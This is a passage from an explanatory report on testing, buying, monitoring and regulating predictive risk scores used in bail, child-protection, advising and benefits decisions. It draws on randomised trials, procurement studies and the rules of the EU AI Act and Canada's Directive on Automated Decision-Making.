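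In the early counts, 53.1% of people got a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge saw their scores, compared with 52.4% when the judge didn't. Unnecessary cash bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage points lower when the judge saw the scores, and signature bonds followed by a new crime were about 1.1 points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement for any of the three kinds of misconduct.

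No group in the trial had the tool decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results for that arrangement. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25% when deciding without the tool. Following the tool automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, particularly for non-white people.

Whether that is worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, it favours the judge even if unnecessary cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as the crime. It does not favour the tool at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The researchers also prompted the language model Llama 3 with the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judge. However, a single prompt to a 2024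 model shows little about how later models would behave.

These findings are compatible with the earlier bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which an algorithm could have outperformed judges. That study simulated a machine-learning model built for the purpose, whereas the Public Safety Assessment is a weighted sum of a few facts about age and criminal history. One algorithm's advantage over judges in one court does not show that other algorithms would outperform judges elsewhere.

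The final results came in January 2024, after a two-year follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the scores had moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. Yet 28% of all people whose scores the court could see committed a new crime, compared with 27% of those whose scores it could not see. The study also found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

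Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. The first is that the tool predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The second is that the type of bail affects few people's behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that figure applies to people with the second-highest score, the formula above gives a reduction in misbehavior of 13% × 5%, or less than one percentage point. Among 1,000 such people, the scores would have changed 130 decisions and prevented six or seven people from misbehaving.

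### How many cases a trial needs

Griffin and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect", which is more than a trial can show. A trial can only show that any effect is probably smaller than some amount, which depends on the number of cases.

The court in the opening example hopes to reduce missed dates from 20% to 18%. The number of cases it needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

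Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size if it is real (80% power). The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1476) / 0.0004, or about 6,000 cases per group. A county with 1,000 suitable cases a year would need 12 years to fill both groups, and by then it would probably have replaced the model. Detecting a larger fall, from 20% to 16%, would take only about 1,440 cases per group.

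The next table shows what happens if the true fall is 2 points but the court runs a smaller trial.

| Cases per group | Margin of error | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9 points | 13% |
| 1,500 | 2.8 points | 29% |
| 6,000 | 1.4 points | 80% |

With 500 cases per group, about seven out of eight trials would fail to detect a real improvement. The rest would overstate it, because a difference would have to be about 4.9 points or more to count as significant. So a small county shouldn't abandon a score merely because its trial showed no significant effect. If the trial showed a large improvement, the county shouldn't count on later results being as good.

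In Dane County's early data, the rate of new crime was 0.7 percentage points lower among people whose scores the judge saw, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The data were therefore compatible with either a fall of nearly 5 points, about a sixth of all new crime, or a rise of more than 3 points.

A small county can still check whether decisions changed. Detecting a change like the fall in signature bonds from 58% to 45% would take only about 230 cases per group. If the decisions haven't changed at all, the county needn't wait years for outcomes. It can also pool its results with those of other places. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, which ran the Dane County trial, is studying the same tool elsewhere and plans to report combined results. Even this is slow, because the lab requires four years of data, including 24 months of randomisation, according to Iowa Public Radio (Sostaric,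 2018).

### A child-protection trial with better results

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a tool related to the Allegheny one in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected households, they could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal from home within two years. The model relied mostly on the family's past records and didn't use the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

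The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, because the agency's records partly reflect its own decisions. They combined six measures, such as injuries and drug-related visits, into one index. Harm on this index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score. Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children. The share of children with extremely high harm fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%.

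Teams with the score seem to have chosen better which children to investigate, even though they didn't investigate more families or more of the children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than those whom teams without the score decided not to investigate. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't. Teams with the score mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family somewhat more often in their notes. The score may have saved workers time on the family's history, so that they could think harder about the new report. An evaluation that counted only how often staff agreed with the score would not have shown these differences.

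There are several reasons for caution:

- If the score did nothing, a difference in the index at least this large would still occur about 4.6% of the time, which is only just below the usual 5% limit.
- The researchers named the six measures before the trial, but not the index. All six improved, but none of them significantly at the 5% level.
- The trial found no significant change in removals or new reports, although it was too small to say much about removals.
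- The findings on race rest on 170 Black children. Without the score, teams were far more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, and with the score this gap largely disappeared.
- An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups. Grimon and Mills traced this to a software problem, and chance could explain the corrected figures.
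- The study belongs to a research programme led partly by the tool's main developer.

The score was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children whose scores teams were supposed to see. Reassuringly, these children's outcomes resembled those of children in the comparison group. The trial gives other agencies a good reason to test such a tool, but they shouldn't count on a 21% fall in injuries.

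The method of randomisation matters because many families are reported again. Grimon and Mills kept each household in its original group. Fitzpatrick and co-authors, who studied a similar tool elsewhere, randomised by day and team, so a family without a score at one report could have one at the next. This makes long-term effects harder to detect.

### Advising in Georgia and early warnings in Wisconsin

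Evaluations in education show how hard it is to attribute a good result to prediction. Georgia State University developed MAAPS, an advising programme that gives each student a dedicated adviser for three years. According to Arnold Ventures' *Long term follow up of a randomized controlled trial*, advisers help with academic choices, draw up degree plans and receive alerts when a student goes off track. The trial randomly assigned 10,946 low-income or first-generation students at 11 universities to the programme or to ordinary advising.

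At Georgia State, the programme raised graduation after six years by a statistically significant 7 percentage points. APLU (2023), an association of public universities, reported a 15-point gain for Black students in its slides. But Georgia State was only one of 11 universities in the trial, which as a whole had found no effect on degree completion after four years. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about a 24% chance of a significant gain at one or more of the 11. Chance is a less likely explanation for Georgia State's result than it would be for another university's, because Georgia State designed the programme and had the most experience with it. For the same reason, other universities may find the result hard to repeat.

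The University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* reports that three universities had statistically significant results by 2019. All three had small caseloads of 150 students per adviser, planned outreach, predictive tracking with early alerts, and regular degree planning. Because each university had all four, comparing them can't show how much the alerts contributed.

A trial could separate the parts by using four groups. The graduation rates here are invented.

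| | No alerts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary caseloads | 50% | 51% |
| Small caseloads | 56% | 57% |

A trial that compares only the first and last cells of the table would show a gain of 7 points, and a vendor might credit all of it to the prediction software. The full table shows that the alerts added 1 point. A university may never be able to measure that effect, because detecting it would take about 39,000 students with alerts and as many without. The university could still see that smaller caseloads are a safer use of its money.

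An observational study by Perdomo and co-authors found that Wisconsin's dropout warning system predicted well but had little detectable effect. Schools may not have acted on the warnings, the help they gave may not have worked, or the effect may have been too small to detect without a trial. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would need to know what each school did for the pupils it was warned about.

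### What a trial can miss

Most trials assume that what happens in one case doesn't affect the others. This assumption often fails when the same staff handle cases both with and without scores, or when places are limited. Suppose a housing office has 100 places, and each place prevents an eviction half the time. When caseworkers see scores for half of the applicants, they give that half 60 places and the other half 40. This prevents 30 evictions in the first group and 20 in the second, so the scores appear to help, even though the total of 50 is the same as it would have been without them.

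Staff may also learn from the scores and apply what they learn to cases without scores, which makes the measured effect too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis of Dane County to each person's first arrest, partly to reduce the chance that earlier cases had influenced the judge. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills checked whether children without scores did worse on days when more of the other children had scores. They found no significant sign of this, but their margins of error were wide. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses a simulation based on the Dane County cases to study how a trial's design can change the measured effect on decisions.

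Randomising whole offices instead of cases reduces this problem, but it requires a much larger trial because cases from the same office tend to have similar outcomes. If each office handles 100 cases and 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between offices, the trial needs about three times as many cases (1 + 99 × 0.02), or about 18,000 per group instead of 6,000.

A trial also tests only the use that the agency allowed, so an agency that wants to use a score for a new purpose needs a new test. In Colorado, only the screening teams saw the score, not the investigators who visited families. If the county later showed it to investigators, or a family court asked for it, the trial would provide no evidence about the effects.

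Some effects never appear in administrative records. A hospital database doesn't show how a mother felt when an investigator questioned her children, and a court database may not show that someone lost a job while waiting in jail for a decision. An agency can record how long decisions take and survey a sample of people in both groups, including those who were investigated and cleared. It should choose these measures before the trial, since people who had a bad experience are often hardest to find afterwards.

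### Whether randomising is fair

Using the last digit of a case number to decide whether a judge gets information about a defendant may seem arbitrary. And if the Colorado score prevents injuries, some children in the comparison group suffered injuries it could have prevented.

Before the trial, nobody knew whether the score would help or harm. Children in the comparison group went through the same decision process as every family before the trial, and children in the other group faced the risk that the score would mislead the team. The alternative is usually to give everyone the score and never find out whether it helps. The case for withholding the score from some children weakens as results come in, so somebody outside the project should review them at agreed dates and be able to stop the trial.

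Consent is harder, because defendants can't choose another court. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method also assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge has their score, because knowing might affect their behaviour. A county can at least announce that a trial is under way and explain how it works, without telling defendants which group they are in.

The case for randomising also depends on the agency using the results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that Dane County would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, four years before the final report found no improvement. The Colorado county also made its tool available for all reported children as soon as the trial ended, so the two groups could not be compared over a longer period. Before a trial starts, an agency should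 write down which result would lead it to withdraw the score, and it should keep the comparison group until it has the results.

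## Buying, maintaining and retiring a system

Few public agencies have the data and staff to build a predictive system, so most buy one. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves.

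Some agencies build their own systems. Durham's police force in England developed a risk model known as HART from the bottom up. *Promises and Pitfalls of Algorithm Use by State Authorities* (Haeri, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) says that decisions to adopt such systems often start at the lower levels of administration. It warns that if staff make the main choices without enough time or expertise, the system may not survive later criticism. An agency that builds its own model can inspect it, change its target and switch it off without asking a vendor. But the agency may depend on one or two analysts, and if they leave, there may be nobody who knows how to maintain the model.

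### How a purchase escapes review

For a large purchase, a city usually publishes a request for proposals. In one of the seven cities, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to pick three vendors for a demonstration. The city signs a contract with the winner, in some places only after a council vote. At each step, someone can ask what the model predicts and which people the vendor tested it on.

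Johnson and colleagues found several ways around these steps:

- Employees can buy anything below a certain price with a city payment card.
- Free tools and gifts fall below every price limit. The company Palantir, for example, donated predictive policing technology to New Orleans.
- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated, often without adding terms of its own.
- A vendor can add AI features to software the city already uses, so there is no new purchase to review.

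A procurement director explained that price limits are meant to sort projects by risk, using price as the measure. This works reasonably well for pencils and school buses, but a free model that ranks 10,000 families for housing could do more harm than an expensive fleet of vans. One city required a contract even for donations. In another, the IT department often learned about cheap tools only after someone had bought them.

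Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches governments outside the formal process. This is their impression from interviews, not a count of purchases. Their definition of AI also includes chatbots and transcription tools, so the share arriving that way may be lower for systems that help decide who gets a benefit. They found the cities they studied through professional contacts, and large cities were overrepresented.

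Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review for purchases, whatever the price. It worked best in a city where every purchase went through the same online system, because the reviewers could be fairly sure of seeing them all. Government-wide procurement rules can make such reviews compulsory.

### What vendors withhold

Cities usually review software for security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers assume that the software does what its programmers intended, so they don't check whether the target is valid or whether the model works for local people. Vendors seldom volunteered this information. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

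When cities did ask for training data, models or accuracy figures for different demographic groups, many vendors refused, often claiming intellectual property rights. Some wouldn't say whether they would use the city's data to train their own models.

A privacy manager whose department asks vendors for figures such as R² said that staff couldn't tell whether the reported value was good. No single threshold would suit every purpose, since the model for German jobseekers was useful with an R² of only 0.15. Asking the vendor how a simple rule performs on the same cases would help more.

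Reviewers also need the authority to stop a purchase. In one city with a compulsory AI review, a vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary", and the IT director refused to buy the product. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

### Terms to settle before signing

An agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied generally had to sign one before they could try a system, and they rarely renegotiated it. Several employees regretted the terms after harms appeared. The table lists terms an agency could ask for, with the problems that interviewees reported.

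| Term | What it should allow | Problem in the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Data and documentation | The agency can export its own data and see what the model uses | Vendors refused access to data on the city's own residents |
| Local test | The agency can try the model on its past cases before it commits to buying | Cities had to sign first |
| Audit | The agency or an outsider can measure errors by group | Vendors refused to provide such figures |
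| Changes | The agency can refuse updates and new AI features | Vendors didn't let cities opt out |
| Support | The vendor helps to investigate errors for as long as the system is in use | One contract allowed five phone calls |
| Exit | The agency can leave if the model fails agreed tests | Cities struggled to break with vendors |

The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, publishes a ready-made addendum that covers several of these points. It requires vendors, for example, to have a plan for incidents and to let governments monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. The addendum doesn't help when an employee accepts a free tool's terms of use with a click.

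The contract should also specify who pays if the system harms people. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes an Arkansas case in which the courts ruled against the state's use of an algorithm to allocate home care. The state had to pay the whole settlement, and the outside developer paid nothing.

A small agency probably can't get all of these terms. The two most worth insisting on are the local test and the exit clause. The local test lets the agency run the model on its own past cases and measure errors by group without seeing the code, so the vendor can keep its trade secrets. The exit clause lets the agency end the contract if the results are poor.

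### What five years cost

The licence is often the only figure in the vendor's offer. The table shows what an invented benefits office might spend over five years.

| Item | First year | Each later year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | $100,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Links to the office's databases | $150,000 | $20,000 | $230,000 |
| Local tests | $60,000 | $15,000 | $120,000 |
| Staff training | $50,000 | $20,000 | $130,000 |
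| Monitoring | $40,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Explanations, corrections and appeals | $60,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Closing the system down | | | $40,000 |
| Total | | | $1,520,000 |

The licence is about a third of the total cost. Even if the vendor gave the software away, the office would still spend $1,020,000, and a gift might never go through a procurement review. The system costs an average of $304,000 a year. If it helped staff recover $150,000 more a year than their old method, the gain would cover the licence but only about half the cost of the whole system.

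Agencies may leave monitoring out of the budget because they expect the vendor to do it. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors often provided no performance evaluations once a system was in use. One city that had bought a gunshot detection system got neither evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so its staff developed their own measures. Many interviewees thought evaluation was the vendor's responsibility, but a vendor has little reason to report results that could lose it a customer.

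### What a model card leaves out

Two kinds of document can help a buyer understand a model. A datasheet describes a dataset, including who collected it, why, and what is missing from it. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses, its training and test data, and its error rates, preferably broken down by group.

Both documents can be accurate and still leave out what determines how the system affects people. The model card would be the same for a county that asks flagged households for payslips and for one that stops their payments. It also might not show who chose the cut-off, who can override a score, how many caseworkers there are, or which method the model replaced.

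AI100 suggests that developers document the social contexts in which a model is likely to work and the organisational processes that led to its adoption. This could help another agency judge whether the system would suit it. For example, a county with three caseworkers might decide against a model that worked in a county with thirty.

### The VI-SPDAT

The VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) spread widely without this kind of information. It is a short questionnaire about a homeless person's health, history and daily life, and each answer can add points. It isn't a trained model, but many American homelessness services used the total like a risk score and offered housing to people with more points first.

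The VI-SPDAT questionnaire came out in 2013, a year after the US Department of Housing and Urban Development issued a rule requiring local services to assess homeless people in a standard way. The rule didn't prescribe this tool, but the tool was free, quick and ready to use, and it spread widely. Its developers meant it as a first screening to identify people who needed a fuller assessment. Many communities instead used the score to decide who got housing, which went far beyond what the evidence supported.

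Researchers later found signs that the score was not equally valid for different racial groups. Black people tended to score lower than white people, but that doesn't prove unequal validity by itself, because the groups' needs might differ. As with the software that predicted healthcare costs, a better test is to compare people with the same score. If 30% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants with 7 points ended up in hospital within a year, the score would understate the Black applicants' needs.

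One possible cause is that the questionnaire relies on people telling a stranger about drug use, mental illness or violence. A person who fears losing custody of a child may falsely answer "no" to three questions, score 6 instead of 9, and miss out on housing that someone else with the same problems could get.

OrgCode, the consultancy that helped to create the questionnaire, eventually decided to phase it out. Communities had built their waiting lists and staff routines around the score, and now had to find another method. An agency that adopts a free tool should ask at the start who will maintain it. It should also test the tool on local people even if hundreds of other agencies already use it, since widespread use may only mean that many agencies needed something quickly.

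### When a reform makes every score too high

A model can also become wrong without anyone changing it, through a gradual distribution shift called drift. When a reform causes drift, the model can make "zombie predictions" that overstate defendants' risk. Koepke and Robinson point out in *Danger Ahead* that legislators in all fifty US states had changed their pretrial systems within five years.

Suppose a county trains a model when 20% of released defendants miss court. It then starts sending reminders, which prevent 40% of missed dates at every level of risk. The overall rate falls to 12%, but the defendants' records look the same as before, so the model still gives them an average score of 0.20.

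| Score | Missed court before the reminders | Missed court after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 6% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 18% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 30% |

The county recommends supervision for anyone who scores at least 0.30, because it decided that a 30% risk justified supervision. A score of 0.30 now corresponds to an 18% risk, so the county would have to raise the cut-off to 0.50 to keep its original standard. If 250 of 1,000 defendants score at least 0.30 and only 70 score at least 0.50, the old cut-off leads the county to recommend supervision for 180 people who don't meet that standard.

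The ranking of the defendants hasn't changed, so the county could correct the scores by multiplying each one by 0.6. If the reminders worked mainly for forgetful people and did little for those without transport, the ranking might change too, and this correction would not be enough.

### Triggers and expiry dates

An agency can decide in advance which results will lead it to review or suspend a model. If the county releases 1,000 defendants each quarter with an average score of 0.20, the model predicts 200 missed dates. Chance alone would very rarely take the actual number below 162 or above 238, so the county could act whenever it falls outside those limits. The fall to 120 would lead the county to act in the first quarter. Narrower limits of 175 and 225 would detect smaller changes, but with four checks a year they would also cause a false alarm in nearly one year out of five.

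The agency has to account for the effects of its own actions when it makes this comparison. If supervision helps people attend court, supervised defendants will miss fewer court dates than the model predicts, even if the model is right about what they would have done unsupervised. The county should therefore look separately at defendants it released without supervision.

Some outcomes also arrive too late to serve as a warning. A child-protection model that predicts removal from home within two years can be wrong for two years before the full results show it. In the meantime, the agency can watch for sudden changes in the number of children flagged, the share of missing entries or the number of overrides. Such a change doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate, but it is a reason to review some cases by hand.

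A trigger works only if someone is watching for it. AI100 raises the possibility of giving models expiration dates so that they don't keep making outdated predictions. Under such a rule, the agency might have to switch a model off after two years unless it passes the local tests again. A major change, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, should bring the date forward.

An update can also require new tests. After independent investigations revealed flaws in Epic's sepsis model, the company released a version with completely different inputs and a different target, according to Johnson, Moharana and colleagues. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data. Hospitals cannot use the old test results to judge a model that has changed this much, even if the product keeps its name.

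An agency can't enforce a model's expiry date if it can't work without the model. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials had to rush to develop a new process and train human assessors. An agency can avoid this by keeping a written record of its previous method and having staff use it on a small share of cases. This takes some time, but it also provides a comparison for the next review.

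### Why agencies have cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They recorded every reason they found for each decision, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Reason | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
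| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
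| The company withdrew the product | 3 | 5% |

The most common reason for the 61 decisions to stop or block a system was doubt about whether it worked, which suggests that better testing before adoption could have prevented some of these failures. Eighteen of the decisions were bans or moratoriums imposed before any known use, many of them on facial recognition. Agencies stopped 3 of the other 43 systems during development, 9 after a pilot, and 31 only after putting them into use. Amsterdam later stopped Smart Check after a pilot as well.

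The list can't show how often public systems fail, because nobody knows how many are in use. Redden and colleagues found their examples by asking experts and searching media reports and official documents. This method probably overstates the role of the media and misses systems that agencies dropped quietly. Legal action is a broad category that includes city council bans, which made up 9 of its 19 cases.

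Some agencies have stopped using predictive systems without a scandal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to review PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and the review informed the state's decision not to continue.

A study by Johnson and colleagues of 40 campaigns against algorithms helps explain why some systems last longer than others. Twenty-four of the campaigns had led to the algorithm being abandoned in at least one place. The researchers chose well-documented cases and included consumer products, so 24 out of 40 isn't a general success rate. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on other people, who often didn't know that an algorithm was involved. Independent products such as chatbots were also easier to abandon than algorithms that other parts of an organisation depended on.

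### Illinois withdraws a child-protection tool

In December 2017, the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services announced that it would stop using Rapid Safety Feedback, a $366,000 programme to identify children at risk of death or serious injury. The Associated Press (2017) quoted the department's director, Beverly Walker, as saying that the programme "didn't seem to be predicting much". The nonprofit Eckerd Connects ran the programme with a for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. According to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017), it scored children after someone reported suspected abuse to the department's hotline.

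Gizmodo, citing a Chicago Tribune investigation, reports that the programme gave 4,100 children a 90% probability of death or serious injury within two years, and 369 children a probability of 100%. If the 90% figure had been accurate, about 3,700 of those 4,100 children would have died or been seriously injured. The programme also did not flag two children under the age of two who died after several allegations of abuse.

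In its *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, Eckerd Connects defended the model, saying that a score showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of death or severe harm and did not mean that the child would come to harm. It conceded that the wording on the department's portal had been confusing, and said it had corrected the wording as soon as it learned of the problem. A measure of similarity can still help rank cases, but a caseworker who sees "100 percent" next to a child's name is unlikely to read it as a measure of similarity.

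Any tool will miss some cases, so the two missed deaths don't show that the ranking was poor. To judge the ranking, the department would have had to find all the children who later came to serious harm and count how many had received high scores. The 90% and 100% figures are stronger evidence of a problem, because the portal presented them as probabilities and they were clearly wrong.

The department's records may have been part of the problem. Eckerd said the department had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied, and that better data would have produced different results. The department planned to change how it indexed and linked investigations. A silent run on local cases could have revealed the data errors and the misleading percentages before any caseworker saw a score.

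The department had also bought the system without competitive bidding. George Sheldon, the director who made the deal, had worked closely with Eckerd in Florida, according to a Tribune story quoted in *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017). A later Tribune article, quoted in the blog post *Flaws in stupid horrible algorithm revealed because it made numerical predictions* (2018), says two inspectors general found mismanagement because Sheldon and the department had classified the arrangement as a grant instead of a no-bid contract.

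### What remains after a system stops

Switching off a model doesn't undo the decisions it has already influenced. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues found that in most of their cases where an algorithm had been in use, its owner didn't reconsider past decisions. Oregon stopped using a child-welfare screening tool four years into a pilot, two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. As far as the researchers know, it didn't reopen closed investigations. But after protests, British exam boards withdrew every grade that an algorithm had assigned and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments.

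An agency can prepare for errors discovered later by recording the score, the model version and the resulting decision in each case. If it finds that the scores were too high for six months, it can use these records to identify the people affected and review their cases, starting with those who are still detained or without a benefit.

A product that one agency drops may also continue elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police dropped the predictive policing software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica, and another company has since acquired some of its technology. Eckerd likewise said it was still working with organisations across the country to improve its model. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for its product's former names and for the agencies that have stopped using it, then call those agencies to find out why.

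## Rules that apply before a system is used

Most of the checks described so far are optional for agencies, but some governments now require a few of them before an agency may use a predictive system. The strictest rules forbid certain uses. Others allow a use on conditions such as an impact assessment (a documented review of the system's likely effects on people), and the weakest only require the agency to tell the public that the system exists.

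### Who has to do what

The table compares five sets of rules as they stand in late 2026.

| Rules | What triggers them | Who must act | What the public can see | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A use on the Act's high-risk list, such as deciding on benefits | The developer and the agency that uses the system | An entry in an EU database, except for police and migration uses | Fines, though each country decides how far public bodies can be fined |
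| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A system that makes or supports a federal decision about a client | The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | The results of the impact assessment | Internal sanctions under the Financial Administration Act |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | The federal agency and its chief AI officer | A yearly inventory of AI uses | The agency must stop using the system |
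| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | A tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, or deals with the public directly | Central government departments | A record on the government's website | No legal penalty |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | The agency's decision to publish | Any public body that takes part | An entry written by the agency | No penalty under the register itself |

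An agency whose system falls outside the trigger can ignore everything else in the row. If a caseworker sees a risk score, reads the file and then decides, Canada's rules apply because the score supports the decision. Under the American rules, the agency could argue that the score was one consideration among several and so not a principal basis for the decision.

The American and Canadian rules apply to federal bodies, but most of the bail, child-protection and food-assistance systems in the earlier sections belong to states, counties or cities. So do the ten child-protection pilots that ACF is paying for. Medicare's WISeR programme is federal, so the memorandum can apply to it.

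### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2, 2025, the AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or assessing their personality. A police force may not, for example, calculate a burglary score for each resident from age, debts and address. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already relies on objective facts linked to the crime. It also doesn't cover predictions about places, such as which streets will have the most burglaries.

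The ban covers only systems that rely "solely" on profiling, so a police force that combines a profile with other evidence can argue that its system is high-risk rather than banned. This wording limits the ban to the crudest systems, but it also gives police and courts a reason to look for facts about what a person has done before they rely on a score.

### High-risk uses and the new dates

The Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide whether people get, keep or lose essential benefits and services. It also covers many uses in education, policing, migration and the courts. Developers can seek an exception for a listed system by arguing that it does only a narrow task and poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. A model that scores benefit claimants would therefore be hard to exempt.

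Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, and design it so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Agencies must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, although Green's review suggests that such staff often miss a system's errors.

Public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page. The assessment has to describe:

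- how the agency will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The agency then notifies the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. It doesn't have to wait for approval.

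None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July because the technical standards were late and several countries had not set up their regulators. For the public uses described here, they will now take effect on December 2, 2027. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes line by line.

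The compliance deadline is later for systems already in use. If a city starts using a welfare model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the city and the developer have until August 2, 2030 to comply. A city that starts using a new model in January 2028 must comply from the first day. This gives agencies a reason to buy models early and then avoid redesigning them, even if they may need it.

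The amendments also change what the duties involve:

- An agency that has already done a data protection assessment can refer to it or copy parts of it into the rights assessment. This saves work, but privacy is only one of the rights at stake, and a document about data security may contain little about a family that loses its benefit.
- The EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire, possibly as an automated tool.
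- Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, must request documents under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which can obtain them from the developer or agency. They keep any powers they have under other laws.
- Developers and agencies may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if other data won't do and they follow strict safeguards. This removes one obstacle to measuring errors by group.

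Enforcement of the rights assessment looks weak. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover for breaches of listed duties. The list includes an agency's general duties as a user, but not its duty to carry out the rights assessment. The 2026 amendments expanded the list without adding that duty. Each country has to set its own penalties for skipping an assessment, so they may vary.

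### Canada's directive

Canada has required impact assessments for longer, under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive applies to any system, tool or statistical model that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. It covers simple rules as well as machine learning, which avoids arguments about what counts as AI. It doesn't cover systems still in testing or the offices that report directly to Parliament, such as the auditor general's.

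Before a system goes live, the department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. At every level, the department must test for bias, monitor results, consult lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision. If the department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to inspect and test it and to bring in outside auditors. Such a rule would have helped the American cities whose vendors refused to share accuracy figures.

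According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must also complete a new and updated assessment when a system is significantly modified.

### A benefits model in the Canadian questionnaire

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. In the example below, a department wants to use a model that ranks benefit claims for review, with an officer making each decision. The maximum scores are official, but the department's scores are invented.

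| Risk area | Maximum | Score | What might raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | Many claimants are disabled |
| System | 17 | 8 | An outside firm developed the model |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | Staff can't easily explain a score |
| Decision | 8 | 5 | The decision concerns access to benefits |
| Impact | 52 | 27 | A delayed payment could leave someone unable to pay rent |
| Data | 55 | 29 | The model uses personal information from several sources |
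| Total | 169 | 90 | |

The total is the raw impact score. Dividing 90 by 169 gives 53%, which falls in Level III (51% to 75%), or "high impact".

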